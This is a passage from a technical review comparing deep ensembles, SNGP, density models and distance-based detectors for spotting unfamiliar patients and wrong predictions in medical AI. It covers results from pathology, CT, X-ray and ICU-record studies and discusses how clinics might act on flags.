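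The table compares the ensembles' calibration error and remaining error on familiar images. To calculate the remaining error, the researchers scored each case by how much the members' outlines differed, discarded cases step by step, starting with those whose outlines differed most, and averaged the error of the cases left. Lower is better for both measures.

| Images | Calibration error, folds | Calibration error, seeds | Remaining error, folds | Remaining error, seeds |
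|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 0.093 |
| CT | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| Retina | 0.199 | 0.179 | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Ensembles whose members differed only in seed were better calibrated than fold ensembles on all three data sets, and the differences were statistically significant. They were also slightly better at failure detection, but none of those differences was significant. Part of the advantage may come from each seed member training on all the images, while each fold member trained on only 80% of them. The fold ensembles did better on one measure, with uncertainty that was a slightly closer match to where human experts disagreed on CT and retinal images.

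Kirscher and colleagues also held out unfamiliar images: 23 CT scans with cysts that distort an organ's outline, 95 retinal photographs from another eye centre, and MRI scans of four patients from another site. Neither ensemble was consistently better on these. They compared the quality of the outlines and uncertainty under shift, not detection AUROC, so the study doesn't show which kind of ensemble is better at recognising unfamiliar images.

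### Pathology: foreign tissue and other hospitals

Researchers have tested ensembles most often in pathology. A scanned tissue slide is too large for a network to process at once, so researchers cut it into small square tiles and the network classifies each one, for example as tumour or normal tissue.

Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes (*Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, 2020). Their OOD inputs were lymph nodes containing a different cancer, squamous cell carcinoma from the head and neck. Well-differentiated squamous tumours, which still resemble the tissue they grew from, look least like the breast cancers in the training data. The table gives the detection AUROC for all the squamous tumours and for the five well-differentiated cases.

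| Method | All squamous tumours | Well-differentiated only |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.641 | 0.706 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.598 | 0.675 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.732 | 0.816 |
| One network trained with mixup | 0.863 | 0.865 |

Every method used the confidence of its final prediction as the score, so the ensemble's gain of about 0.1 came from averaging. Mixup, which trains a single network on blends of two images and their labels, beat the ensemble of five ordinary networks here. Although the ensemble's AUROC was 0.732, a threshold that caught 95% of the squamous tiles would also have falsely flagged 93% of the familiar ones.

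The missed warnings did little harm in this case, because the ensemble still classified 90% of the tiles from the squamous slides correctly. Its accuracy was lower, at 78%, on colon cancer in lymph nodes, although that cancer is of the same broad type as the breast cancers in its training data. Thagaard and colleagues conclude that users should not expect current methods to flag new abnormalities.

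In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) proposed replacing a deep ensemble with one network that has several output layers, to reduce computation. Both methods could detect lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells, in lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. In 2023 Linmans and colleagues extended the comparison to bowel tissue found in prostate biopsies.

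Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava object to these tests in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* They point out that tissue from another organ is easy to detect because it looks very different from the training data. Flagging it also serves no purpose if it doesn't change the diagnosis, as can happen with a piece of bowel in a prostate biopsy. They would rather always flag new tissue types, and flag altered images of known types only when the model gets them wrong.

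Two other pathology studies come closer to that second aim because they test failure detection at unfamiliar hospitals. In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) trained five small ResNet-18 networks on Dutch lymph-node slides and tested them on Dutch and Swedish ones. They measured how well each score separated wrong predictions from right ones, and the table gives the AUROCs at the usual decision threshold of 50%.

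| Score | Dutch slides | Swedish slides |
|---|---|---|
| One network, closeness to 50% | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Ensemble average, closeness to 50% | 0.818 | 0.791 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.824 | 0.768 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.828 | 0.769 |

The spread of the ensemble members' predictions was the best score on familiar Dutch slides. On Swedish slides it was worse than a single network's confidence, and only the ensemble's average still helped. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues suggest that the members' predictions vary about as much on slides from the new hospital as on familiar ones. This is discouraging because a hospital most needs a warning system when the data change.

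They also tested lobular carcinoma, a less common breast cancer that is harder to see under the microscope. Failure detection was much worse there than for the common ductal type. The ensemble's average gave an AUROC of 0.678 for lobular tiles and 0.842 for ductal ones, compared with 0.663 and 0.829 for one network, so the ensemble's advantage was small for both.

Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, trained ensembles of five ResNet-34 networks on slides from three of five Dutch clinics and tested them on the other two. They discarded the least confident tiles step by step and averaged the accuracy on the remaining tiles. In the split where the new clinics used a familiar scanner, one network averaged 0.938 and the ensemble 0.935 on the new clinics. On the familiar clinics, one network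 averaged 0.911 and the ensemble 0.917. All these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

The ensemble did make the results more repeatable, with a standard deviation on the new clinics of 0.004 over five runs, against 0.009 for a single network. Tiles from the new clinics were also easier to classify than those from the familiar ones. Mehrtens and colleagues compared confidence, entropy and variance as scores and chose confidence as well suited to the task.

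### A clear failure: wrist fractures

*Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection* (Raisuddin, Vaattovaara and colleagues, 2021) tested variance on cases where a warning would have been valuable. The Finnish team trained its networks on 1,946 wrist examinations, none of which had needed a CT scan for diagnosis. On 207 further ordinary cases, the system recognised fractures with a task AUROC of 0.99. On 105 cases where doctors had needed a CT scan to decide, the AUROC fell to 0.84, and the system missed 8 of the 20 fractures.

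The researchers expected these hard cases to look different from ordinary ones. They trained an ensemble of nine networks and used the variance of its predictions to separate the two groups. The detection AUROC was only 0.62 (95% CI 0.56 to 0.68), and smaller ensembles did no better. The researchers did not report the same test for a single network's confidence, so it is unclear how the two methods compare.

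The X-rays of the hard cases may not have been OOD. All of them came from the same hospital as the training data. Doctors usually order a CT scan when a patient's symptoms suggest a fracture that the X-ray does not show, so these cases may be unusual for reasons outside the image. In some of the missed cases, Raisuddin and colleagues found no visible sign of the fracture on the X-ray. Two radiologists who read the same X-rays each found only 8 of the 20 fractures, fewer than the system did. If an X-ray looks like that of a normal wrist, all nine networks can be expected to classify it as normal.

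### What separates the successes from the failures

The size of the shift is the best-supported explanation, because several groups varied it while keeping their models the same. Thagaard and colleagues' ensemble did better on the tumours that looked least like its training data, and most of Wong and colleagues' methods detected the African ultrasound images more easily than those from the other site. In the drug study, detection improved with each step away from the original screen. However, the larger shifts also changed the equipment or the laboratory, so these results do not show that detection improves equally for patients who are medically more unusual.

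Pretraining also matters. Oh and colleagues used images of eight types of breast tumour and nine types of bowel tissue, left out two or three types at a time, and trained on the remaining six. They compared networks that started with random weights and networks that started with weights learned from other images. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the left-out types with two network designs, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). "Tissue" means pretraining on 19 million pathology images with a method called SwAV, and "photographs" means pretraining on ImageNet. The ensembles had four members.

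| Network and starting weights | Images | One network's confidence | Ensemble's predictive entropy | Ensemble's mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | Breast | 0.579 | 0.592 | 0.618 |
| ResNet-50, random | Bowel | 0.566 | 0.578 | 0.624 |
| ResNet-50, tissue | Breast | 0.794 | 0.839 | 0.771 |
| ResNet-50, tissue | Bowel | 0.809 | 0.844 | 0.786 |
| ViT, photographs | Breast | 0.686 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
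| ViT, photographs | Bowel | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.874 |

Pretraining a ResNet-50 on tissue images raised a single network's AUROC by more than 0.2, several times the gain from using an ensemble. But pretraining did not always help. A ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs classified only 44% of the familiar breast images correctly, and using its mutual information to detect new types worked no better than guessing.

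Oh and colleagues tested 28 combinations of network, starting weights and image set. The ensemble's entropy beat a single network's confidence in all of them, by 0.01 to 0.06. Mutual information, which measures disagreement, beat the single network in 20 combinations but beat the ensemble's entropy in only nine. On these images, averaging the networks' predictions therefore improved on a single network more reliably than measuring their disagreement did.

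Disagreement did relatively well when the networks started from random weights, beating the ensemble's entropy in three of four combinations, compared with six of 24 for pretrained networks. Members that start from the same pretrained weights may end up too similar to disagree usefully, as happens when members share most of their network. This is a conjecture, because the networks that started from random weights were also much less accurate, and Oh and colleagues did not vary the members' similarity separately.

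The wrist ensemble might have done better with pretrained weights. Raisuddin and colleagues avoided them so that the nine members would differ more, and they acknowledge that this may have hurt performance. In Oh and colleagues' study, mutual information from networks that started from random weights gave AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.66, a range that includes the 0.62 for wrists. Most of their pretrained ensembles reached 0.73 or more. However, a pretrained ensemble still could not have detected fractures that the X-rays don't show.

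The evidence about ensemble size is weak. The ECG and drug studies, which found the most useful disagreement, used 15 and 10 members, while the pathology ensembles had four or five. But the wrist ensemble had nine and failed, and four pretrained networks did well on bowel tissue. Only the wrist study reports detection results for several ensemble sizes, and its smaller ensembles did similarly or worse. The other studies differ in too many other ways to show how much ensemble size matters.

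None of these groups isolated the effect of the number of classes. The wrist system and most of the pathology networks have two classes, and Oh and colleagues' networks have six. More classes give an uncertain network more ways to spread its probability, so confidence should be a better warning with six classes than with two. The heart tracings fit this reasoning only loosely, because each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and confidence still detected unknown conditions with AUROCs above 0.7, perhaps because the score adds up the uncertainty from nine such questions.

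The answer also depends on whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar images or wrong predictions. Oh and colleagues also blurred, discoloured and otherwise damaged their test images, then measured how well each score picked out the misclassified ones, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one. A single network's confidence beat the ensemble's mutual information in 25 of the 28 combinations. For the ViT pretrained on photographs, confidence scored 0.75 on bowel tissue and mutual information 0.62, even though mutual information had been slightly better at detecting new tissue types with the same network.

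## Are detectors that measure distance from the training data better?

Ensemble members learn to predict outcomes, and their training does not reward them for recognising patients who resemble the training data. Other detectors model the distribution of the training data or measure how far a new patient lies from it. These detectors are very good at recognising records from a different database, where a single network's confidence often fails. SNGP also detected MIMIC-III patients whose data had been altered better than an ensemble did. No detector reliably finds patients who differ only slightly from the training population.

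### Modelling the training data

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a patient's data and then rebuilds it. In the Amsterdam study by Zadorozhny and colleagues, one half of the network turned 56 features into 20 numbers, and the other half tried to recover the 56 features from them. Developers train both halves on ID patients to make the reconstruction error small, and the same error then serves as the warning score:

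score = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the patient's record and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Twenty numbers can't hold 56 independent values, so the network has to rely on regularities in the data. For example, mean arterial pressure is roughly one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic, so a blood pressure of 120/60 goes with a mean of 80. If a faulty record combines 120/60 with a mean of 120, the network will probably rebuild the mean closer to 80. The error is then large, even though all three values would pass a range check.

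Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) assumes that a few hidden factors drive all the measurements:

x = μ + Wt + ε

The vector t holds the factors, W describes how strongly each factor affects each measurement, μ is the average patient, and ε is random noise with variance σ². Under this model the training data form a bell curve in many dimensions with covariance C = WWᵀ + σ²I. The density at x falls as the squared distance from the average patient grows, measured relative to the spread of the data in each direction:

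d² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose systolic and diastolic pressure have a correlation of 0.9. A patient with both pressures two standard deviations above average has a d² of 4.2. A patient whose systolic pressure is two standard deviations above average and whose diastolic pressure is two below has a d² of 80, because high systolic pressure rarely occurs with low diastolic pressure.

A normalising flow does without the bell-curve assumption. It learns a reversible function f that reshapes the training data into a standard bell curve φ, and calculates the density of a new patient as

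log p(x) = log φ(f(x)) + log |det f′(x)|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the data around x. For example, suppose the natural logarithm of C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the median CRP is 10. The function f(x) = ln(x/10), which has a slope of 1/x, then converts CRP values to a standard bell curve. A CRP of 20 becomes 0.69, where the curve has a height of 0.31. Multiplying that height by the slope, 1/20, gives a density of about 0.016. Real flows chain many learned steps of this kind, and the Amsterdam study used 20.

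### Measuring distance inside a network

A hospital that already has a mortality network can measure distance in that network's internal features, usually the output h(x) of its last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis detector needs the average features μ_c of the training patients in each outcome class c and their shared covariance Σ:

score = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared distance used in PPCA, but computed on features instead of raw data, with one centre for patients who died and another for survivors. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest training patient. Neither method requires retraining.

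Neither method can detect differences in information the network has discarded. If a network's only feature were 0.8 × lactate, the distance between a newborn and an adult with the same lactate would be zero. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), which applies SNGP to tissue slides, calls this problem feature collapse.

SNGP prevents the collapse with spectral normalisation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch any input, and SNGP rescales the weights during training to keep it below a limit. Suppose each layer computes x + g(x), and g multiplies distances by at most c, where c is less than 1. For any two patients x and x′,

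(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

With c = 0.5, three layers can shrink the distance between two patients to one eighth at most, so different patients stay apart.

The output layer of SNGP then approximates a Gaussian process with the RBF kernel described earlier, so its uncertainty is low only near training data. An exact Gaussian process compares each new patient with every training patient. SNGP avoids this by passing the features through a fixed set of random cosine functions, then calculating a mean m and a variance σ² for the logit in one short step. The variance is the warning score, and SNGP can also use it to pull predictions for unfamiliar patients towards 50% by dividing m by √(1 + πσ²/8).

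*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* rates SNGP as equal to a deep ensemble at OOD detection, while using close to the compute needed to run one network. It adds that SNGP does not capture uncertainty about which of several different solutions is right, which a deep ensemble samples by training its members independently.

### SNGP against an ensemble on MIMIC-III

*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025), from the Leipzig group whose toy data had favoured SNGP over an ensemble, compared the two methods on patients. Both predicted death in hospital on MIMIC-III, as in the group's earlier study, with an AUROC of about 0.85 on that task. The ensemble had eight transformers of different sizes, and its score was the standard deviation of their outputs. The SNGP score was the average variance of four SNGP transformers, so the comparison does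 not show how well a single SNGP would do.

The researchers created OOD patients by altering real records, in which each entry is a measurement with its time. In one version they replaced entries with random numbers. In the other they replaced them with real entries from other patients, so each entry was plausible by itself but might not fit the rest of the record. They altered anywhere from a few of a record's entries to all of them. They set the detection threshold at the 70th percentile of the scores of unaltered test patients.

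| Altered records | Missed by the ensemble | Missed by SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random entries | 1.62% | under 0.7% |
| Entries from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

This threshold also flags 30% of ordinary patients, and a detector that flagged patients at random at that rate would miss 70% of the altered ones. Both methods therefore do much better than chance on swapped entries. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the miss rates would correspond to detection AUROCs of about 0.75 for the ensemble and 0.82 for SNGP.

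The ensemble also missed even some patients for whom more than half of the entries were random numbers, while SNGP caught the heavily altered ones. In a two-dimensional toy example with stripes of data, the ensemble detected almost none of the points in the gaps between the stripes, while SNGP detected all of them. This supports the group's earlier argument that ensembles are weakest between clusters of training patients.

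SNGP lost much of its advantage when applied to patients instead of toy data. Lindenmeyer and colleagues suggest that neither the attention layers in their transformers nor the final averaging over all of a patient's entries preserves distances. The swapped records also may not represent real OOD patients well. Many entries are routine readings such as heart rate, so swapping them may leave an ordinary record, while other swaps may produce combinations that no living patient could have.

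### Test groups from a hospital's own records

Zadorozhny and colleagues used real patients as OOD groups. Every medical data set has inclusion criteria, so developers can train the detector only on eligible patients and then test it on the people they excluded. Some criteria are fixed, such as age, while others can change during a stay, such as the treatment a patient receives. Developers can also test the detector on patients with new diseases or with diseases deliberately withheld from training.

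The Amsterdam model predicts whether a patient will die or return to the ICU within a week of discharge, so its training patients were on their last day in the ICU. Most of the detectors gave higher scores to patients who were further from discharge, and the flow separated those four to five days away almost perfectly. Patients on drugs that support blood pressure and heart function were excluded from training, and the flow detected them with AUROCs as high as 0.97 to 0.98, even though it had to infer the treatment from other data. These patients are much sicker than those about to leave the ICU, so a simple severity score might find many of them too.

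The flow's AUROC was above 0.90 for the confirmed COVID-19 patients and also for 140 suspected ones, some of whom presumably did not have the disease. The autoencoder, PPCA and a variational autoencoder, which encodes each patient as a bell curve instead of a point, had AUROCs above 0.70 for the confirmed patients. The training records end in 2016, so the flow may have responded partly to changes in care and recording since then.

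Zadorozhny and colleagues did not test ensembles or other methods based on predictive uncertainty, because these had done badly in Ulmer and colleagues' tests. Their results therefore show that density models can find out-of-distribution patients, but not that an ensemble would miss them. They also warn that a density model can flag patients from a rare outcome class. Only 4.9% of the Amsterdam patients died or returned, and a detector that flagged them would withhold predictions from the patients who most need them.

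### Twenty-four detectors on two databases

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) ran a broader comparison of seven density-based detectors and 17 detectors that work on a trained mortality network, using data from 54,826 eICU patients and 18,180 MIMIC-IV patients. They did not test an ensemble. In the far-OOD test, they trained on one database and treated the other as OOD. In the near-OOD tests, they split one database by a single characteristic, for example training on patients over 70 and treating younger ones as OOD.

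The table gives detection AUROCs, averaged over five runs. In the care-unit test, patients first admitted to the cardiovascular ICU counted as ID and all other patients as OOD. The deep Gaussian process is closely related to SNGP. The Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and confidence scores come from a ResNet, a network whose layers add their output to their input.

| Detector | eICU vs MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV vs eICU | Other care units, MIMIC-IV | Under 70, MIMIC-IV | Under 70, eICU |
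|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 | 0.500 |
| PPCA | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.568 | 0.513 |
| Normalising flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.516 | 0.497 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 0.734 | 0.982 | 0.598 | 0.516 | 0.495 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 | 0.516 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.577 | 0.543 | 0.501 |
| One network's confidence | 0.636 | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.539 | 0.471 |

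The autoencoder, PPCA and Mahalanobis distance almost always detected patients from the database they weren't trained on. The network trained on MIMIC-IV was more confident about eICU patients than about MIMIC-IV patients, so its confidence had an AUROC far below 0.5 for detecting eICU patients. All methods almost entirely failed to detect patients who differed only in age group, and a split by sex gave similar results.

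The deep Gaussian process did worse than plain PPCA in all three tests where detection was possible, and it was the only detector in the Amsterdam study whose scores did not rise with the time to discharge. So although SNGP did better than an ensemble, it isn't necessarily the best choice for a hospital that only wants a detector.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also repeated Ulmer and colleagues' test of multiplying one feature by a large factor. On eICU, the autoencoder's AUROC rose from 0.81 at a factor of 10 to 0.90 at 1,000, as it should when inputs become more extreme. The AUROC for a plain ReLU network's confidence fell from 0.41 to 0.14, while the AUROC for a transformer's confidence rose from 0.51 to 0.71. However, a two-dimensional example showed that transformers can still become more confident in some directions away from the data.

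More recent density models have performed only slightly better than these classical ones. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) introduces a pretrained network that estimates density from a set of reference rows without further training. On a general collection of anomaly-detection tables, the network ranked third among 26 methods with an average AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.879 for a mixture of bell curves and 0.871 for nearest-neighbour distance.

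### Why small differences defeat every method

Some near-OOD patients are undetectable because their population overlaps with the training population. A 69-year-old may have the same blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory values as a 72-year-old in the training data, so no score calculated from those values can tell them apart. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) cites theoretical work on why detection is impossible when the in-distribution and OOD populations overlap. Failing to flag such a patient may not matter, because the training data include many people with the same readings.

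Other near-OOD groups differ slightly in many measurements, and the detectors don't combine these differences effectively. Suppose a group is shifted by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 100 independent measurements. A detector designed for exactly these shifts would reach an AUROC of 0.92. PPCA, which only measures distance from the average patient, would reach about 0.58, because an ordinary patient's squared distance is about 100, with a standard deviation of 14, and the shifts add only 4. PPCA's AUROC is also 0.58 if one measurement shifts by two standard deviations and the other 99 don't shift, because random variation in those 99 hides the change.

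Scores from a mortality network have the opposite weakness, since they react mainly to the few measurements that help predict death and can miss shifts in the others. SNGP keeps more information about the other measurements, but their variation then makes a small shift harder to detect, as it does in PPCA.

### When an unfamiliar patient looks likely

Density models can also rate OOD patients as more typical than ID ones. In the care-unit test, the flow had an AUROC of 0.318, so it usually gave patients from other units a higher density than the cardiovascular patients it was trained on. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not explain this result, but it can happen when the OOD group varies less than the training group. If a measurement has the same average in both groups but half the standard deviation in the OOD group, OOD patients cluster at the centre of the bell curve, where the density is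 highest. Even a perfect density model would then have an AUROC of 0.30.

Missing data could cause the same failure, because many developers fill gaps in a record with average values. An ordinary patient with 100 independent measurements has a squared distance of about 100 from the average patient. An almost empty record filled with averages has a distance near zero, so PPCA would rate it as more familiar than the ordinary patient's record.

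The density also depends on the scale of measurement, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In the earlier CRP example, the density per unit of CRP is 3.5 times as high at a value of 2 as at 20. If the hospital records the logarithm of CRP instead, the order reverses, and the density is 2.9 times as high at 20 as at 2.

Zadorozhny and colleagues expected such failures to be more common with images, where neighbouring pixels are closely related, than with patient records. Their flow's results support this, but the care-unit result shows that the failures can also occur with records.

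### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues object more broadly that nothing in training on ID classes alone makes a network learn what distinguishes them from everything else, so neither its uncertainty nor its features can be used to tell whether an input is OOD. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54.

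Even when the features capture how OOD patients differ from the training data, a detector has to find that difference among many irrelevant features. On networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 0.10 on average by keeping only the feature directions that best separated a particular OOD set. Those directions made detection worse on other OOD sets, so a hospital could not choose them before knowing which patients will arrive.

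Uncertainty fails for a different reason, because a model can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. ImageNet classifiers have low confidence on photographs of several objects, although these come from the same source as the training data, much like a patient whose predicted risk of 50% is based on thousands of similar records. The classifiers are often highly confident about striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class.

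Li and colleagues also apply the objection to epistemic uncertainty, arguing, like D'Angelo and Henning, that enough ID data would remove all disagreement, even about OOD inputs. In their experiment, a Bayesian output layer on top of a fixed network became worse at OOD detection as they added training images. This is a weakness when the ID data determine the model's predictions for every input, as they can for a single linear layer, but a large network can have weights that no training patient constrains.

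The ideal OOD score is the ratio q(x)/p(x), which compares how common a patient's data are among OOD and ID patients, but a density model estimates only p(x). Li and colleagues give the example of a measurement that averages 0 in ID patients and 2 in OOD patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A perfect density model of the ID patients flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only high values raises the AUROC to 0.92, but a developer would have to know that OOD patients tend to have high values.

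Using p(x) alone amounts to assuming that OOD patients are spread evenly over all possible values. This assumption is a sensible default when a hospital knows nothing about those patients, and it works for large differences such as a change of database. The choice between CRP and its logarithm matters because an even spread on one scale is uneven on the other.

### Training on examples of unfamiliar patients

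Developers can collect some OOD examples and train a classifier to recognise them. Li and colleagues tested this by adding an "other" class, made up of cups and skyscrapers, to a network that classified photographs of keyboards and porcupines. The network then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. The OOD examples used for training therefore have to resemble the OOD inputs that the detector will receive.

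*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) compares Mahalanobis distance with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on CT scans. Both use features from a network that outlines lung tumours. The forest is trained on ID and OOD scans and needs as few as 20 of each. The table gives detection AUROCs for both methods and for the network's confidence.

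| Scans | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Forest trained on OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer | 0.957 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blood clots in the lung | 0.886 | 0.873 | 0.958 |
| Chest scans, no COVID-19 | 0.866 | 0.845 | 0.933 |
| COVID-19 (not among the examples) | 0.894 | 0.712 | 0.947 |
| Breast cancer (not among the examples) | 0.919 | 0.964 | 0.973 |

Mahalanobis distance was excellent on abdominal scans but worse than the network's own confidence on three of the four sets of chest scans. The forest was best throughout, including on COVID-19 and breast cancer, the two diseases missing from its training examples. COVID-19 was not entirely new to it, though, because those examples included chest scans without COVID-19 from the same imaging collection as the COVID-19 scans. On breast cancer, it beat Mahalanobis distance by only 0.009.

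A hospital could build the same kind of detector for patient records using the kinds of patient groups that Zadorozhny and colleagues used for testing, since every data set excludes some patients. The hospital would need to set aside some of those groups to test the detector, and it would still have no examples of diseases that have not yet appeared.

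## What can a clinic do with a flag?

When a system flags a patient, the doctor can check the record for errors, order another test, ask a colleague or set the predicted risk aside. The right response depends on whether the flag means that the patient is unlike the training data or that the prediction is probably wrong, and either can be true without the other.

### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

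In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on tissue slides. They then applied a network to the same two types of cancer from other organs. All of these slides were OOD, but the network correctly identified 98.6% of the 700 squamous cell cancers, which came from the cervix, the oesophagus, and the head and neck. Flagging all 700 would have caught only about ten errors.

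The opposite can happen when the link between readings and outcome changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict the risk of death using data from COVID-19 patients before vaccination. Once vaccines were widely available, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk. If the model's inputs do not include vaccination, vaccinated patients can look just like the training patients, and a score computed from those inputs has no basis for flagging them.

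Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, object that much OOD research is meant to catch a classifier's mistakes but tests whether a detector can spot outliers. In their example, a classifier separates apes from bears. If researchers label an ape of an unfamiliar breed as an outlier, a detector gets credit for rejecting it even when the classifier recognised it as an ape. The detector also gets credit for keeping a familiar bear that the classifier mistook for an ape. Jaeger and colleagues would instead label each prediction as right or wrong and test whether the detector's score separates the two.

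That label suits diagnoses better than risks. If a mortality model predicts a 30% risk and the patient dies, the prediction was not necessarily wrong, because about three in ten patients with that risk die. A hospital can only check predictions for groups, for instance by comparing predicted and observed death rates among flagged patients and among the rest. If flags identify bad predictions, the gap should be larger for the flagged patients.

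### Counting the errors that get through

Jaeger and colleagues measure failure detection with the area under the risk-coverage curve. They rank a classifier's predictions by confidence, calculate the error rate among the most confident ones, and recalculate it as they include more predictions. The measure is the average of these error rates, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions and one is wrong. If the wrong prediction has the lowest confidence, the four error rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, and the average is 6%. If it has the highest confidence, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the average is 52%.

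The measure improves when the classifier is more accurate as well as when the warning score is better, and researchers disagree about whether it should. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) avoid it in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* because an ensemble usually makes fewer errors than one network, which lowers its curve even if its warnings are no better. They use the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method can also raise this AUROC by making its classifier worse, because the added errors may be easy to spot. The AUROC shows whether the warning score itself has improved, but a hospital choosing a complete system should care most about the errors that go unflagged.

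Jaeger and colleagues compared single-network confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, Mahalanobis distance and several methods designed to predict errors. They tested these on six image collections with a wide range of shifts, but did not test deep ensembles. CAMELYON, one of the collections, contains images of lymph-node tissue with and without tumour, including some from a hospital that was not in the training data. The table gives the average error rate on CAMELYON for an ordinary convolutional network and a vision transformer (ViT).

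| Network and score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, confidence | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Convolutional network, dropout average | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| Convolutional network, dropout mutual information | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| ViT, confidence | 0.01% | 6.3% |
| ViT, dropout mutual information | 0.01% | 31.6% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis distance | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Dropout helped slightly on the familiar hospitals and hurt on the new one. Across all six collections, the confidence of one network or of its dropout average was the best score or close to it, except when the images showed classes missing from the training data. Detectors built for OOD inputs were best only when the missing classes were grossly different. Mutual information should rise under shift if it measures a lack of knowledge, but it did not do systematically better under shift.

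Bernhardt and colleagues tested deep ensembles in a comparison of nine scores on six medical image collections, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound, mostly without shift. Their ensembles had three members, and the score was the average probability of the predicted class, not the spread between members. The ensembles were more accurate than a single network on all six collections, but their scores were not consistently better at separating right from wrong predictions. Although an AUROC above 0.75 was possible on every collection, a large share of the errors on most collections went unflagged when the researchers accepted false alarms on 20% of the correct predictions. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports a similar result on four biomedical tasks under shift, where none of the scores reliably prevented unflagged errors.

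Rounding can cause part of the problem. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, and Jaeger and colleagues found that very confident predictions then often round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 0.949 with 64 bits and 0.859 with 32. A hospital that compares an ensemble with a single network should rule out this error first, because it makes the single network look worse than it is.

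### Referring uncertain slides to a pathologist

Dolezal and colleagues used dropout instead of an ensemble. Their network makes 30 dropout predictions for each tile of a slide, and the standard deviation of these predictions is the tile's uncertainty. The system discards tiles whose uncertainty is above a threshold, averages the uncertainty of the rest, and compares that average with a second threshold. A slide above the second threshold gets a low-confidence label, and a pathologist would have to decide without the network's answer.

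They chose the thresholds that best separated right from wrong predictions, using only the training slides. Researchers in earlier pathology studies had chosen theirs after seeing the uncertainties of the validation slides, which makes results look better than a new hospital could expect. The table gives the results for slides from two outside sources, a national research collection (CPTAC) and the Mayo Clinic.

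| Source | Accuracy, all slides | Accuracy, high-confidence slides |
|---|---|---|
| CPTAC | 85.3% | 97.5% |
| Mayo Clinic | 94.1% | 100% |

The low-confidence slides from the Mayo Clinic still had a task AUROC of 0.94, so the system referred many slides that it could have classified. Discarding the slides with predictions nearest 50% would also have raised accuracy, so the improvement doesn't show that the spread of dropout predictions adds anything to a single network's confidence.

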